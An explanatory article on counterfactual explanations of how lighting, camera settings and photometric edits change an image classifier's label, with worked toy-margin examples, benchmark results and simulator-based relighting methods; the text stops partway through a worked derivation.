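# Counterfactual Explanations of How Lighting and Other Input Changes Alter an Image Classifier's Output, and Their Effect on Operator Trust

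## What a lighting counterfactual is

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label for what it shows. A counterfactual explanation of that label is a statement, or a second picture, showing a change to the input that would have given a different label. A lighting counterfactual is a counterfactual explanation in which only the light on the scene changes.

Suppose a classifier labels images from a camera at a depot gate. At noon it labels a delivery van "van", but at dusk it labels the same van, stopped in the same place, "car". The operator is the person who uses the label to decide or act, and who can accept or overrule it. Here the operator must decide whether to open the gate and whether to keep using the labels for the rest of the evening. The classifier's overall accuracy isn't enough to settle either decision. It would be more useful to know how the light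 would have had to differ for the label to be "van". The operator could then judge whether a floodlight is worth switching on. Knowing this might also help with calibrated trust, which is trust that matches how reliable the system is in the current conditions.

Failures of this kind are common. Lengyel, Garg and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Day-Night Domain Adaptation with a Physics Prior*, trained a network on daytime photographs of ten kinds of object. It labelled about 80% of new daytime photographs correctly and about 48% of night ones. Broader training has not removed the problem. Im, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement Plasticity*, tested CLIP, a model that learned from pictures and captions on the web. Its accuracy fell from 87.6% on a standard set of images to 49.0% on images from that set re-photographed by a camera on automatic exposure, and to 37.7% on a second collection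 with more varied lighting.

The usual explanation of an image classifier's output is an attribution map, or saliency map, which marks how much each part of the image contributed. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, point out that such maps do not help a person understand what might have led to a different outcome. A map of the dusk photograph might highlight the van's windscreen, but the operator would still not know whether more light would have helped.

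### Scores, probabilities and the margin

A classifier computes a number, called a score or logit, for each class. The label is the class with the highest score. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum, so that the probabilities add up to one. The decision margin is the score of the predicted class minus the score of its strongest rival. If the margin falls below zero, the rival has the higher score and the label changes.

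Operators often see only the top probability, called "confidence". In *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) photographed images under varied light and camera settings and found, with three different networks, that high-confidence photographs were more likely to get the right label. But Im and colleagues warn that a badly exposed photograph can also yield high confidence and a wrong label. The operator also can't tell from a confidence of 0.55, even a well-calibrated one, whether more light would raise or lower it.

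A toy classifier small enough to work by hand makes these quantities concrete. Its images have just two patches, a bright one with pixel value *b* and a dark one with pixel value *d*, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Think of the sunlit side panel of the van and the shaded strip of road beneath it. The classifier knows two classes, "van" and "car", and the margin in favour of "van" is

m = 10(b − d) − 3.

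With b = 0.6 and d = 0.2, the margin is 10 × 0.4 − 3 = 1.0. For two classes the softmax reduces to 1/(1 + e^−m), which gives "van" a probability of about 0.73. The classifier responds only to the difference between the patches, so dimming both by the same factor shrinks the margin and eventually flips the decision. The margin works the same way in a real network, which has millions of weights instead of two numbers.

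### How light becomes a pixel value

The classifier receives only the numbers a camera produces from a scene. In the simplified textbook model that Brown teaches in *Image Formation*, a source emits light, a surface reflects it, and part of the reflected light passes through the lens to the sensor. For matte surfaces, *Albedo Drift* (Woo, 2026) expresses the image as albedo times shading, where albedo belongs to the surface and shading changes with the light. If the van's panel has an albedo of 0.75 and the shading there is 0.8, the pixel value is 0.6. An albedo of 0.6 under shading of 1.0 also gives 0.6. A single pixel value is therefore not enough to tell a bright light on a dark surface from a dim light on a pale one.

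Light also varies in ways other than intensity. Lengyel and colleagues list intensity alongside the colour of the source, the shadows and shading that follow from the shape of the scene, and direct reflections on shiny materials. Outdoors there are in effect two sources, the sun and the sky, and *Olbedo* (2026), a dataset of aerial images, models their contributions to shading separately. As the sun sets, its contribution disappears while the sky still gives some light. Dimming a noon image uniformly therefore does not reproduce dusk, when a sunlit panel has lost much more light than a strip that was already in shadow.

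*Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2024) explains that three settings control how much light a camera registers, and that each has a side effect. A higher ISO makes the sensor more sensitive but can add noise. A slower shutter lets in more light but blurs anything that moves. A wider aperture brightens the picture but keeps less of the scene in focus. The camera's processor then cleans up the signal. *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) lists the usual steps, including noise removal, white balance (which cancels the colour of the light so that grey things look grey) and tone mapping (which squeezes a wide range of intensities into the narrow range a screen can show). After tone mapping, doubling the light no longer doubles the pixel value.

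An experiment in the same 2024 paper by Baek and colleagues shows how much the camera matters. They displayed images on a screen in a dark room, photographed the screen with the ceiling lamps on and off, and gave the photographs to ResNet-50, a widely used network that scored 86.3% on the originals. On automatic exposure, it scored 34.4% with the lamps on and 30.0% with them off. With the best manual settings, it scored 79.0% with the lamps on and 78.5% with them off. The lamps therefore changed accuracy by at most about four points, and the camera settings changed it by more than forty. The set-up understates the effect of the lamps because a screen gives off its own light, so the group built a second collection from objects that do not glow. Still, when an operator blames dusk for a wrong label, the cause may be how the camera reacted to the dusk.

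### The definition and the search

In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) gave the definition that most later work builds on. They wrote for people subject to automated decisions. In their example, a bank refused a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have accepted the same applicant with £45,000. The general form is that the system returned score *p* because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned *p′* if those variables had had other stated values and everything else had stayed the same. This describes how the output depends on facts outside the machine, so it doesn't require describing the millions of weights inside.

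To find such a statement, a computer searches for a changed input x′ that makes this expression as small as possible:

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original input, such as the dusk photograph, and f is the classifier. The search adjusts the input and keeps the classifier's weights fixed, whereas training adjusts the weights to fit the data. The wanted output is y′, for instance a high score for "van". The squared term is the loss, which is zero when x′ produces exactly the wanted output and grows as the output gets further from y′. The last term, d(x, x′), measures how far the changed input is from the original. The number λ sets how much the loss counts relative to this distance. When λ is small, the search tends to stay close to x even if the label does not change. Wachter and colleagues therefore solve the problem repeatedly, raising λ each time, until the output is close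 enough to y′. They also start from several random points because a search can get stuck, and the different results can serve as several explanations of one decision.

The result depends on how distance is measured. The researchers suggest dividing the absolute change in each variable by that variable's typical spread in the data (its median absolute deviation from the median), then adding up the results. A variable that differs widely from case to case can then change a lot without adding much to the distance. Adding up absolute changes also tends to leave most variables untouched, which keeps the explanation short. Their law-school example shows the effect of a poor distance measure. A network predicted students' first-year grades from earlier grades, an entrance test and race, which the data coded as 0 or 1. With plain squared distance, the search made no arithmetic errors but proposed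 students who could not exist, with race values of 0.3 or −0.4. When the researchers forced race to be 0 or 1, it proposed previous grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4, which are also impossible.

Lighting changes fit badly into this scheme. A distance measure that favors changing few variables suits a loan form, where income is one entry. In a photograph the variables are pixels, and the sun going behind a building changes nearly all of them, so the measured distance is very large. A general search for the nearest image with another label will almost always find a smaller change, and will return a lighting counterfactual only if its designer restricts it to changes that light can make.

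Later definitions for images keep the core requirement but differ on what else they require. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) accepts any image that changes the classification as a counterfactual explanation and judges its quality by how close it is to the original. In *FiRe* (2026), the new image should also preserve whatever is irrelevant to the decision, which for the depot means the same van in the same spot. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) object in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* that the field has focused too narrowly on realistic images and small changes, and they also ask for fidelity, understandability and sufficiency.

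Wachter and colleagues note that a counterfactual that changes someone's race shows that the decision depended on race, but one that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant. This limit follows from the definition of a counterfactual, so it also applies to lighting. If a search returns an image of the van with a taller roof in the same dusk light, the operator cannot conclude that the dusk made no difference.

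### Neighbouring ideas

Average robustness is a property of a classifier over a whole collection of images. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018) describes the best-known test of it, ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of computer-generated damage (noise, blur, weather effects and so on) to a standard set of photographs, at five strengths each. The score helps a buyer choose between two classifiers, but it doesn't explain why this van got the wrong label this evening.

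Sensitivity at one image is the rate at which the margin changes as the input changes slightly. In the toy classifier the rate is 10 for the bright patch and −10 for the dark one, so raising b by 0.01 raises the margin by 0.1. Sensitivity alone does not determine whether a change flips the decision, because that also depends on the size of the margin. A counterfactual explanation gives a specific alternative input at which the label has changed.

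The fourth idea, the adversarial example, is an input that someone has altered on purpose, often imperceptibly, so that the classifier errs. Researchers dispute where the boundary between adversarial examples and counterfactuals lies, and it is harder to draw than the earlier ones. An attacker looks for the smallest change to an image that changes its label, which is the same search used to find a counterfactual. Wachter and colleagues call an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name", but they see two differences. Attackers use distances that spread tiny changes over many pixels, and the resulting images lie slightly outside the space of real images, so they do not describe a possible world. Wachter and colleagues thought counterfactuals would not be reliable explanations for pictures until researchers could characterise natural images better.

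Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both differences. Other researchers had fooled networks by changing a single pixel, which is as sparse as a change can be but explains nothing. Others had printed adversarial images, photographed them with cheap cameras, and found that they still fooled networks, so these images clearly can occur in the world. Browne and Swift argue that an explanation differs from an attack because the changed variables mean something to the person reading it, as income does and the redness of one pixel does not.

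Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, distinguishes the two with a thought experiment about a classifier of handwritten digits that is never wrong. Counterfactuals exist for this classifier, because a "3" can be changed until it really does look like a 9 and is labeled "9". Adversarial examples do not, because they must be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual may be labeled correctly or incorrectly. Freiesleben adds a lesser difference, that a counterfactual should be as close to the original as possible, while an adversarial example can be further away. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) compares the methods used to generate each and derives conditions under which popular ones are equivalent.

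Freiesleben seems right about the definition, and Browne and Swift about what makes an explanation useful. The depot example shows how the two views fit together. Brightening the mislabeled dusk photograph until the label becomes "van" produces a counterfactual with a correct label, which nobody would call an attack. Dimming the noon photograph just enough to change its label to "car" produces an image that is both a lighting counterfactual and an adversarial example.

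A realistic counterfactual shows a condition the operator could encounter that evening, such as the van in weaker light that may arrive in twenty minutes. An invisible pattern of altered pixels also reveals something true about the classifier, but the sun will not produce it and the operator cannot watch for it. The printed attacks prove that realism is not enough, because the operator must also be able to put the change into words, such as "less light from the west."

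### Changing the pixels and changing the light

"What if it had been brighter?" can mean two things. One is what the classifier would output if someone edited these pixels to make them brighter. Editing the image and running the classifier again gives an exact answer. The other is what the classifier would output if there had been more light at the gate. Answering that requires the photograph the camera would have taken. Someone has to wait for the right light to take it, or else compute or estimate it, and errors in the resulting picture can make the answer wrong.

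The toy classifier shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose the sun supplies half the light on the bright patch and none of the light on the dark one, and the camera keeps its settings. Removing the sun lowers b from 0.6 to 0.3 and leaves d at 0.2, so the margin drops to −2 and the label changes to "car". A search for the nearest pixels that change the label, using squared distance, stops just beyond b = 0.55 and d = 0.25. The total change is 0.1, compared with 0.3 for removing the sun. In the image the search finds, the bright patch is darker and the dark patch is brighter, which thin cloud might cause but a setting sun would not.

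The camera can also cancel out a change in the light. If all the light at the gate halves and the camera doubles its exposure, b, d and the margin of 1.0 stay the same. Someone who simulated the evening by halving the pixel values would wrongly predict a misclassification.

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) compares how well a range of models performed on computed image corruptions and in real bad conditions. These models label every pixel of a street scene, so they are related to image classifiers but not quite the same. Averaged over all types of corruption, the two sets of results correlated fairly well, at 0.759. The correlation was 0.867 between computed and real snow, but 0.270 between computed brightness changes and real night. The night comparison is harsh because the brightness corruption makes images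 lighter, but it is still a reason not to treat "brightness" in a benchmark as "time of day".

The 2024 study by Baek and colleagues tested image classifiers. Training ResNet-50 on heavily edited images raised its accuracy on ImageNet-C from 51.0% to 57.4%, but its accuracy on photographs taken under real changes of light and camera settings fell from 49.6% to 49.1%. Adding real photographs of that kind to the training data, instead of the heavily edited images, raised accuracy on such photographs to 55.8%. These figures are averages over many images, so they don't show how often a classifier would give different outputs for an edited picture and a real one of a particular van.

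Part of the gap has a physical cause that editing cannot remove. In poor light, few photons reach the sensor and the picture is noisy. In strong light, the sensor saturates and bright areas turn a featureless white. Im and colleagues write that later processing often cannot recover information the sensor did not capture. Brightening the dusk photograph also brightens its noise, whereas a floodlight at the gate would have given the camera more light to record.

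## Changing the brightness, contrast and colour of an image

The simplest way to produce a lighting counterfactual is to change the brightness, contrast or colour of an existing image, which is called a photometric edit. This needs no new photograph, no knowledge of the scene and no access to the classifier's weights, so an operator at the depot gate could have an answer within seconds. But the edit only imitates a change in lighting, sometimes badly.

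### Drawing a response curve

We can start with the noon photograph of the van and choose an edit with one adjustable number, such as a factor that multiplies every pixel. We then pick a range and step for that number, for instance 0.2 to 2.0 in steps of 0.1. For each of the 19 values, we apply the edit to the original photograph, run the classifier on the result and record the margin in favour of "van". Plotting the margins against the values gives the response curve, and the flip point is the value at which the curve crosses zero.

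The margin usually crosses zero between two tested values. If it is positive at 0.8 and negative at 0.7, a test at 0.75 halves the gap, and each further test halves it again. The labels alone would be enough to locate the flip point, but the margins can also show a flip approaching, as a slow fall towards zero.

A curve can cross zero several times, and a coarse step can miss a narrow stretch where the label changes and then changes back. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) proves that an edit can change the label only if the movement in the predicted class's score, plus the largest movement in any rival's score, is at least as big as the original margin. With a margin of 1.0, an edit that moves every score by less than 0.5 cannot change the label. The proof holds for any classifier, image and edit, but it doesn't by itself reduce the number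 of classifier runs, because measuring how far the scores moved requires running the classifier on the edited image, which already gives the label. Reducing the number of runs requires a way to predict the curve from a few measurements.

### The formulas, worked on the toy classifier

Let x be a pixel value between 0 and 1, and x′ its value after the edit. An edit can push a value outside that range, so software clips the result: anything below 0 becomes 0 and anything above 1 becomes 1. The common edits are:

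- Gain: x′ = clip(a · x)
- Offset: x′ = clip(x + c)
- Gamma: x′ = clip(x^γ)
- Contrast: x′ = clip(μ + k · (x − μ)), where μ is the average pixel value of the image
- Colour balance: a separate gain for the red, green and blue values of each pixel

Gain multiplies each pixel value by a constant, and offset adds a constant to it. Gamma changes the values between black and white but leaves pure black and pure white unchanged. According to the documentation of *transform_adjust_gamma* in the image library torchvision, a gamma above 1 makes shadows darker and a gamma below 1 makes dark regions lighter. A contrast factor below 1 moves every pixel towards the average, and a factor of zero makes the image a flat grey. Multiplying red by 1.1 and blue by 0.8 while leaving green unchanged gives the image a warm cast, like light from a low sun.

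The toy classifier has the margin 10(b − d) − 3, with a bright patch b = 0.6 and a dark patch d = 0.2. A gain of a changes the patches to 0.6a and 0.2a, so the margin becomes 4a − 3. It reaches zero at a = 0.75, so the decision flips when the image is 25 per cent dimmer. Brightening the image raises the margin at first, to about 3.67 at a gain of 1.67, where the bright patch reaches its maximum of 1. Beyond that gain only the dark patch gets brighter, so the margin falls as 7 − 2a and the decision also flips at a gain of 3.5.

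Adding the same offset to both patches, by contrast, keeps their difference at 0.4 and the margin at 1.0 for any offset between −0.2 and 0.4. Below −0.2, the dark patch stays at 0 while the bright one keeps getting darker, and the decision flips at −0.3. Above 0.4, the bright patch stays at 1 while the dark one keeps getting brighter, and the decision flips at 0.5. The response curve is therefore flat between −0.2 and 0.4 and drops steeply on either side, where clipping reduces the contrast enough to change the label.

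| Edit | Value at which the toy decision flips | Average brightness there (originally 0.40) |
|---|---|---|
| Gain, darkening | a = 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Offset, darkening | c = −0.3 | 0.15 |
| Gamma, darkening | γ ≈ 2.17 | 0.18 |
| Contrast, flattening | k = 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Gamma, brightening | γ ≈ 0.42 | 0.66 |
| Gain, brightening | a = 3.5 | 0.85 |
| Offset, brightening | c = 0.5 | 0.85 |

There is no single brightness at which this classifier stops outputting "van". The darkening edits change the label at an average brightness of 0.30, 0.15 or 0.18, depending on the edit, and the contrast edit changes it without changing the average. The contrast edit produces an image with b = 0.55 and d = 0.25, which the earlier search for the nearest pixels also found. A statement such as "the label would have changed if the picture had been darker" is therefore incomplete without specifying which edit was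 used.

This is easy to overlook because "brightness" can mean different formulas in different software. In PyTorch's *adjust_brightness*, it is a gain, so a factor of 0 gives a black image and a factor of 2 doubles the brightness. ImageNet-C, the benchmark of computer-generated damage described earlier, uses an offset. Its code (adapted in YAMLE, a machine-learning package) adds between 0.1 and 0.5 to the largest of a pixel's three colour values and keeps the hue and saturation fixed, so it never darkens a pixel. On the toy image, the four weakest settings would leave the margin at 1.0, and the strongest would bring it to exactly zero.

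"Contrast" also has more than one meaning. A factor of 0 in torchvision's *transform_adjust_contrast* gives solid grey, as in the formula above. In Kornia, another image-processing library, a contrast factor of 0 gives solid black, and the documentation includes a warning that the output differs from torchvision's. Two engineers using different libraries could therefore correctly report different contrast flip points for the same van.

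### How an edit differs from a change of light

Multiplying every pixel value by the same gain is physically correct, apart from the noise, in one case. Every light source must dim by that same factor, with fixed camera settings and pixel values proportional to light. This follows from the rendering equation, a standard formula in computer graphics and the starting point for *RoboStressBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The equation expresses the light leaving a point on a surface as a sum over all the directions from which light arrives. Each term multiplies the incoming light by how strongly the surface reflects it towards the camera and by how squarely it strikes the surface. Dimming every source by the same factor therefore reduces every term, and so the sum, by that factor.

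Applying a single gain to the whole image cannot reproduce dusk, because sunlight and skylight dim by different amounts. The shadow of the gatepost also moves across the road, and the bright reflection on the windscreen moves or disappears. Each point in the scene therefore needs its own brightness factor, which depends on the scene's shapes and materials. Relighting models try to estimate these factors.

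Even when all the light dims equally, the flip point may be in pixel values when the operator expects a measure of light. Many cameras store roughly the light raised to the power 1/2.2, which gives dark tones more of the scale. If the toy image came from such a camera, a pixel gain of 0.75 would correspond to 0.75^2.2, or about 53 per cent of the original light, so a 25 per cent drop in pixel values would mean losing nearly half the light.

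Darkening a noon photograph with a gain also leaves out the noise of a photograph taken on a dark evening. ImageNet-C imitates this "shot noise" by drawing a random photon count for each pixel. At its mildest strength for full-sized images, a pure white pixel stands for 60 photons, so the toy's bright patch would average 36 photons and its dark patch 12. If each patch were a single pixel, random variation in these counts would flip the decision in roughly one photograph in six, with the average brightness unchanged.

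Editing also destroys detail. Once clipping has turned two pale greys into the same white, no later edit can separate them. Rounding similarly merges shades when an image is dimmed. An ordinary image file has 256 levels per colour, and dimming it to a tenth leaves about 26, so brightening it again produces bands instead of smooth shading.

Without clipping or rounding, some edits are fully reversible, and changing the classifier's weights can compensate for them. If a gain of 0.75 dims every image, replacing the 10 in the toy formula with 13.3 restores the original margins. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes the same method on a real network that classifies 12 breeds of cat and dog. Without seeing any of the photographs, an AI model called Astra had to rewrite the weights so that the network would still give its original answers after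 a known change to every photograph. The first layer can exactly undo a change of colours, and Astra succeeded on all 20 attempts at the two easier levels. The two harder levels could also change brightness nonlinearly, blur the image and add noise. Astra succeeded on only 8 of 10 attempts at the first of these and 7 of 10 at the second, because blur and noise destroy detail.

The last difference is that the camera or software may cancel the change before the image reaches the classifier. Automatic exposure can do this before the picture is taken, as in the earlier example of the halved light, and software can do it afterwards. Suppose a program subtracts each image's average from its pixels and divides by their spread. The toy's two patches would then become +1 and −1 whatever the gain or offset, and the response curve would be flat until clipping or rounding set in. The more common practice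 of subtracting constants computed once from the training data does not cancel the change. Anyone drawing a curve therefore needs to know which normalisation the classifier uses, and must apply the edit before it.

*Image-Based Method For Measuring And Classification Of Iron Ore Pellets* (2025) reports that some brightness changes were so severe that the system produced no predictions. The remedies were to adjust the lightness of each image to a standard for the dataset and to train on images with large brightness changes.

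### What the benchmarks measured

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, set the pattern for this kind of measurement. The networks they tested are now old, but the results still illustrate how much the choice of edit matters. They published each network's errors as a percentage of those of AlexNet, an older network. Converted back to ordinary error rates, the results for ResNet-50 were 23.9% on clean images, about 32% on images with added brightness and about 61% on images with reduced contrast. Brightness did the least damage of all 15 corruptions. However, the contrast edit was drastic, keeping only 5% to 40% of the original contrast, so the difference reflects the chosen strengths as much as the network.

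They also built sequences in which the brightness of one image changes slightly from frame to frame, which is close to a response curve. ResNet-50 changed its label at about 3% of the steps. Over a sequence of 30 steps, that averages nearly one change per image, although a few images whose labels switch back and forth could account for many of the changes.

Monteiro and Loubes (2026), in *Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations*, drew response curves for a whole collection of images. They trained a small network, which reached 91% accuracy, on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 tiny greyscale pictures of clothing. They then added an offset to every test image at 21 settings from dark to bright, clipped the results, and counted how often the network gave each label. The brightest setting changed almost 20% of the labels, while darkening changed few.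 Clipping probably explains much of this asymmetry, because the pictures have black backgrounds, which a negative offset leaves unchanged but a positive one turns grey.

The curves also differed by class. As the images brightened, the network assigned the labels "sandal" and "sneaker" less often, "ankle boot" more often, and "bag" far more often. Monteiro and Loubes interpret the rise in "bag" as an improvement, since the handle becomes easier to see. Their curves don't establish that, because they include both correct and incorrect labels. A network that labelled any pale, filled-in square a bag would produce the same rise. They also left out any normalisation layer, and they caution that their analysis would be compromised for algorithms that standardise the data first. The 20% figure therefore applies to a network with little protection against an offset.

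Current models that take both pictures and text withstand such edits much better. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 of them, from the Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma families, with multiple-choice questions about images. It used 42 kinds of damage at three strengths each and 7 on-or-off edits, for a total of 133 settings. The darkening edit multiplies brightness by 0.7, 0.3 or 0.1, and the contrast edit uses the same three factors. The main comparison covers nine of the models, which answered between 85 and 91% of questions correctly with clean images on MMBench, the question set that depends more on the image. Removing the image lowered their accuracy by 46.7 points on average.

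| Edit, on MMBench | Average loss of accuracy, nine models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Automatic contrast stretching | 0.0 |
| Darkening to a tenth | 1.6 |
| Conversion to greyscale | 3.2 |
| Swapping the colour channels | 3.2 |
| Equalising the spread of brightness | 3.5 |
| Frosted-glass blur, mildest strength | 8.1 |
| Inverting the colours | 10.1 |
| Turning the image upside down | 10.3 |
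| Enlarging by interpolation, strongest | 30.7 |

The toy classifier's output would have flipped at the mildest darkening factor, since 4 × 0.7 − 3 is −0.2. For the real models, the two milder factors made no measurable difference. The averages rose by 0.1 or 0.2 points, which is one or two questions out of 869. Reduced contrast is not among the five most harmful kinds of damage for any of the nine models. This only loosely limits its effect, because the fifth most harmful kind lowered scores by 5.7 to 12.7 points at the strongest level, depending on the model.

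The figure for extreme darkening is uncertain because two results for the three Qwen models are inconsistent. In a separate breakdown, these models lose 3.99 points of accuracy, but on average they went from right to wrong on only about 3.1% of questions, and the loss of accuracy cannot be larger than that. The loss is small on either figure. However, more answers can change than the loss indicates, because some go from wrong to right and offset the others. Of the questions that Qwen3-VL-8B had answered correctly, it got 4.4% wrong after the strongest darkening.

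Saxena and colleagues suggest that brightness edits do little harm because they preserve the spatial relations within each small patch of the image, whereas blurring and resizing disturb them, but they did not test this directly. They also found that stronger edits do not reliably do more harm. In 30% of the cases on MMBench, and 56% on a second set with harder reasoning questions, a milder edit did more harm than a stronger one. Testing only the extremes could therefore miss a flip point between them.

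The noise results matter more for dusk. With shot noise at the strongest level, the Qwen models lost 5.1 points and Gemma lost 12.9. The strengths of noise and darkening have no common unit, so this does not prove that noise matters more than dimness at a real gate. But the darkening edit leaves out noise, a part of low light that can do several times as much damage as dimming.

To get closer to real conditions, Wu and colleagues assembled about 7,200 examples from found photographs, new photographs and realistic edits. They separate scenes that are too dark or too bright throughout from scenes where only part is, such as a patch of glare or a deep shadow, which a single gain or offset applied to the whole image cannot produce. GPT-5.5, a strong model in the spring of 2026, scored 41.8% on scenes that were dark throughout, 53.4% on partly dark scenes and 65.9% on scenes with local glare.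 The scenes and questions differ between categories, so these scores do not isolate the effect of lighting. In a cleaner comparison, which used the same questions before and after a realistic edit, the Qwen3.6 models fell from 64.3% to 40.1%. That drop is far larger than any that darkening caused in VLM-RobustBench, but the edits also covered materials, viewpoints and obstructions, and the published average does not show how much of the drop was due to lighting.

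## Showing the same scene under different light

Relighting can move a shadow or dim the sun more than the sky, which a photometric edit cannot do. It requires either a three-dimensional description of the scene, from which a computer calculates a new picture, or a program that has learned from many examples how photographed scenes look in other light. If the classifier labels the new picture differently, it may be sensitive to the light, or the new picture may be wrong, and it is often hard to tell which.

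### Building the scene in a simulator

A simulator stores a scene as a list of shapes, materials, lamps and camera settings, and computes a picture by tracing how light travels from the lamps to the camera. An engineer can change one lamp, keep everything else the same, and compute a second picture. If the classifier's label differs between the two pictures, the change in lighting caused it.

Ruiz, Bargal and colleagues (2022) built a test of classifiers on this principle in *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing*. They placed 92 computer models of everyday objects, such as cups, hammers and pillows, in a simulated kitchen and lit it in 27 ways, ranging from dark to overexposed and including coloured sunlight and moonlight. They then turned the object, moved the camera around it, raised the camera, shrank the object or slid another object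 in front of it, producing 272,000 images.

Their measure is the share of initially correct predictions that survive a change. They choose a reference condition in which the object is easy to recognise, such as a camera looking down at 45 degrees. If θ₀ is the reference condition and θ the changed one, the measure is

C(θ) = (scenes classified correctly at both θ₀ and θ) / (scenes classified correctly at θ₀)

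Suppose a simulated depot contains 100 vans, and a classifier labels 80 of them correctly at noon. At dusk it labels 60 of those 80 correctly, plus 5 that it got wrong at noon. The measure is 60/80, or 75%, while plain accuracy at dusk is 65%.

Ruiz and colleagues count only the initial successes because networks trained on photographs often fail on computer graphics, whatever the light or the angle. The largest network they tested, a version of ConvNext, scored 86.6% on ordinary photographs but 43.1% on the whole simulated collection. That gap reflects both the changes and the simulation itself. If a classifier cannot recognise a van even at simulated noon, testing it on the same van at dusk would not show the effect of the light, so they leave the van out. As a result, each network is tested on a different set of scenes, and a network with few initial successes is tested only on the scenes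 it finds easiest. They limited this problem by choosing easy reference conditions. With objects at full size, for example, their two largest networks succeeded on 93.8% and 90.5% of the images.

Those last two figures, like the main results, count a prediction as correct if the right class is anywhere among the top five. The researchers chose this rule because the networks also recognize the kitchen table and often ranked it first. The rule is too generous for an operator, who sees a single label. The correct label "van" could drop from first place to fourth, and the prediction would still count as correct.

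The study uses 27 lighting environments for variety and averages its results over them, so it does not measure the effect of light directly. Ruiz and colleagues inferred the effect by comparing two sets of images. In one set, the camera circles the object. Many of the environments have light coming through a window behind the object, so it is backlit from one side and brightly lit from the other. In the other set, the camera stays still and the object turns, which keeps the room's lighting fixed. On average, ConvNext kept more of its correct predictions than Swin, a network of a different design, in both sets, but its lead was larger when the camera moved. Ruiz and colleagues took this as a sign that ConvNext is more robust to changes in light.

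This inference is weak, because a camera that circles the object also sees a different part of the kitchen behind it. ConvNext may just be more robust to background changes. One could easily test the inference directly in the same simulator by keeping the object and camera still, using a bright environment as θ₀, and counting how many correct predictions remain correct in each of the other 26 environments.

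Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021), in *3DB*, varied the surroundings, but they too changed light and background together. Their software can place an object inside a panoramic photograph that serves as both the backdrop and the light source. They tested ResNet-18, a small and now old network, on 16 objects in 20 of these environments. Average accuracy in "gray pier" was a fifth of that in "factory yard". They also tested a coffee mug in all 408 of their environments. The network was most accurate among skies, fields and mountains and least accurate indoors and in cities, and its accuracy was lower where the background contained more edges. Background clutter therefore explains at least part of a difference that could easily have been attributed to light.

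The same software can also vary only the light. Leclerc and colleagues added a control that computes the sky's light at different times of day, which is very close to the question of noon and dusk, but they presented it as an example of how to extend the software, not as an experiment on a classifier.

They checked whether failures in the simulator also occur in reality. They used a three-dimensional model of a real studio room to find, for each of several objects, five arrangements that the network classified correctly and five that it did not. They then recreated each arrangement in the room and photographed it. The network's success or failure on the photograph matched the simulation in 85% of cases. Because half the arrangements were failures by design, a simulator with no predictive value would have matched in about 50%. Agreement was higher for bowls, mugs and sandals than for metal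 objects such as hammers and drills, so it may also be lower for a van with glass and shiny paint. The arrangements differed in the object's position and orientation, not in the light, so the test does not show that the network's results under simulated dusk would match its results under real dusk.

### Following the gradient from the label to the light

With a simulator, users test only the lighting they think to try. If 147 numbers describe the lighting, testing every combination of just two values for each would take more than 10^44 pictures. A differentiable renderer makes this unnecessary because it also calculates how much each pixel would change if each number changed slightly. A search can use this information to adjust the lighting toward a setting that changes the classifier's label.

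Liu, Tao and colleagues (2018) built a fast renderer of this kind in *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*. They assume that all light comes from far away, so the lighting is fully described by how much light arrives from each direction. They write this as a weighted sum of spherical harmonics, standard patterns on a sphere that add up to the lighting as pure tones add up to a sound. The simplest pattern is uniform light from every direction. The next three are each bright on one side and dark on the other, and later patterns are finer. Liu and colleagues use 49 patterns with separate weights for red, green and blue, 147 in all. Because they leave out finer patterns, the search cannot produce light that varies sharply between nearby directions, which is rare in natural light.

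For a matte surface, the value of a pixel in one colour is then

pixel = albedo × (U₁h₁ + U₂h₂ + … + U₄₉h₄₉)

Here each U is the weight of one pattern, and each h is a number that depends only on the pattern and on which way the surface faces. Raising U₁ by a small amount therefore changes the pixel by that amount times albedo times h₁. An ordinary classifier already provides how much its scores change when each pixel changes. To find the effect of one weight on a score, the computer uses the chain rule of calculus, multiplying these two rates of change for each pixel and adding up the results. The search moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the score of the correct class, renders the picture again and repeats. It usually needs fewer than ten rounds, which take a few seconds.

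The toy classifier from the earlier sections shows the same calculation with two weights in place of 147. Let *s* be the strength of the sun and *k* the strength of the sky, both equal to 1 at noon. With the same split between sunlight and skylight as before, b = 0.3s + 0.3k and d = 0.2k. The margin 10(b − d) − 3 then becomes

m = 3s + k − 3

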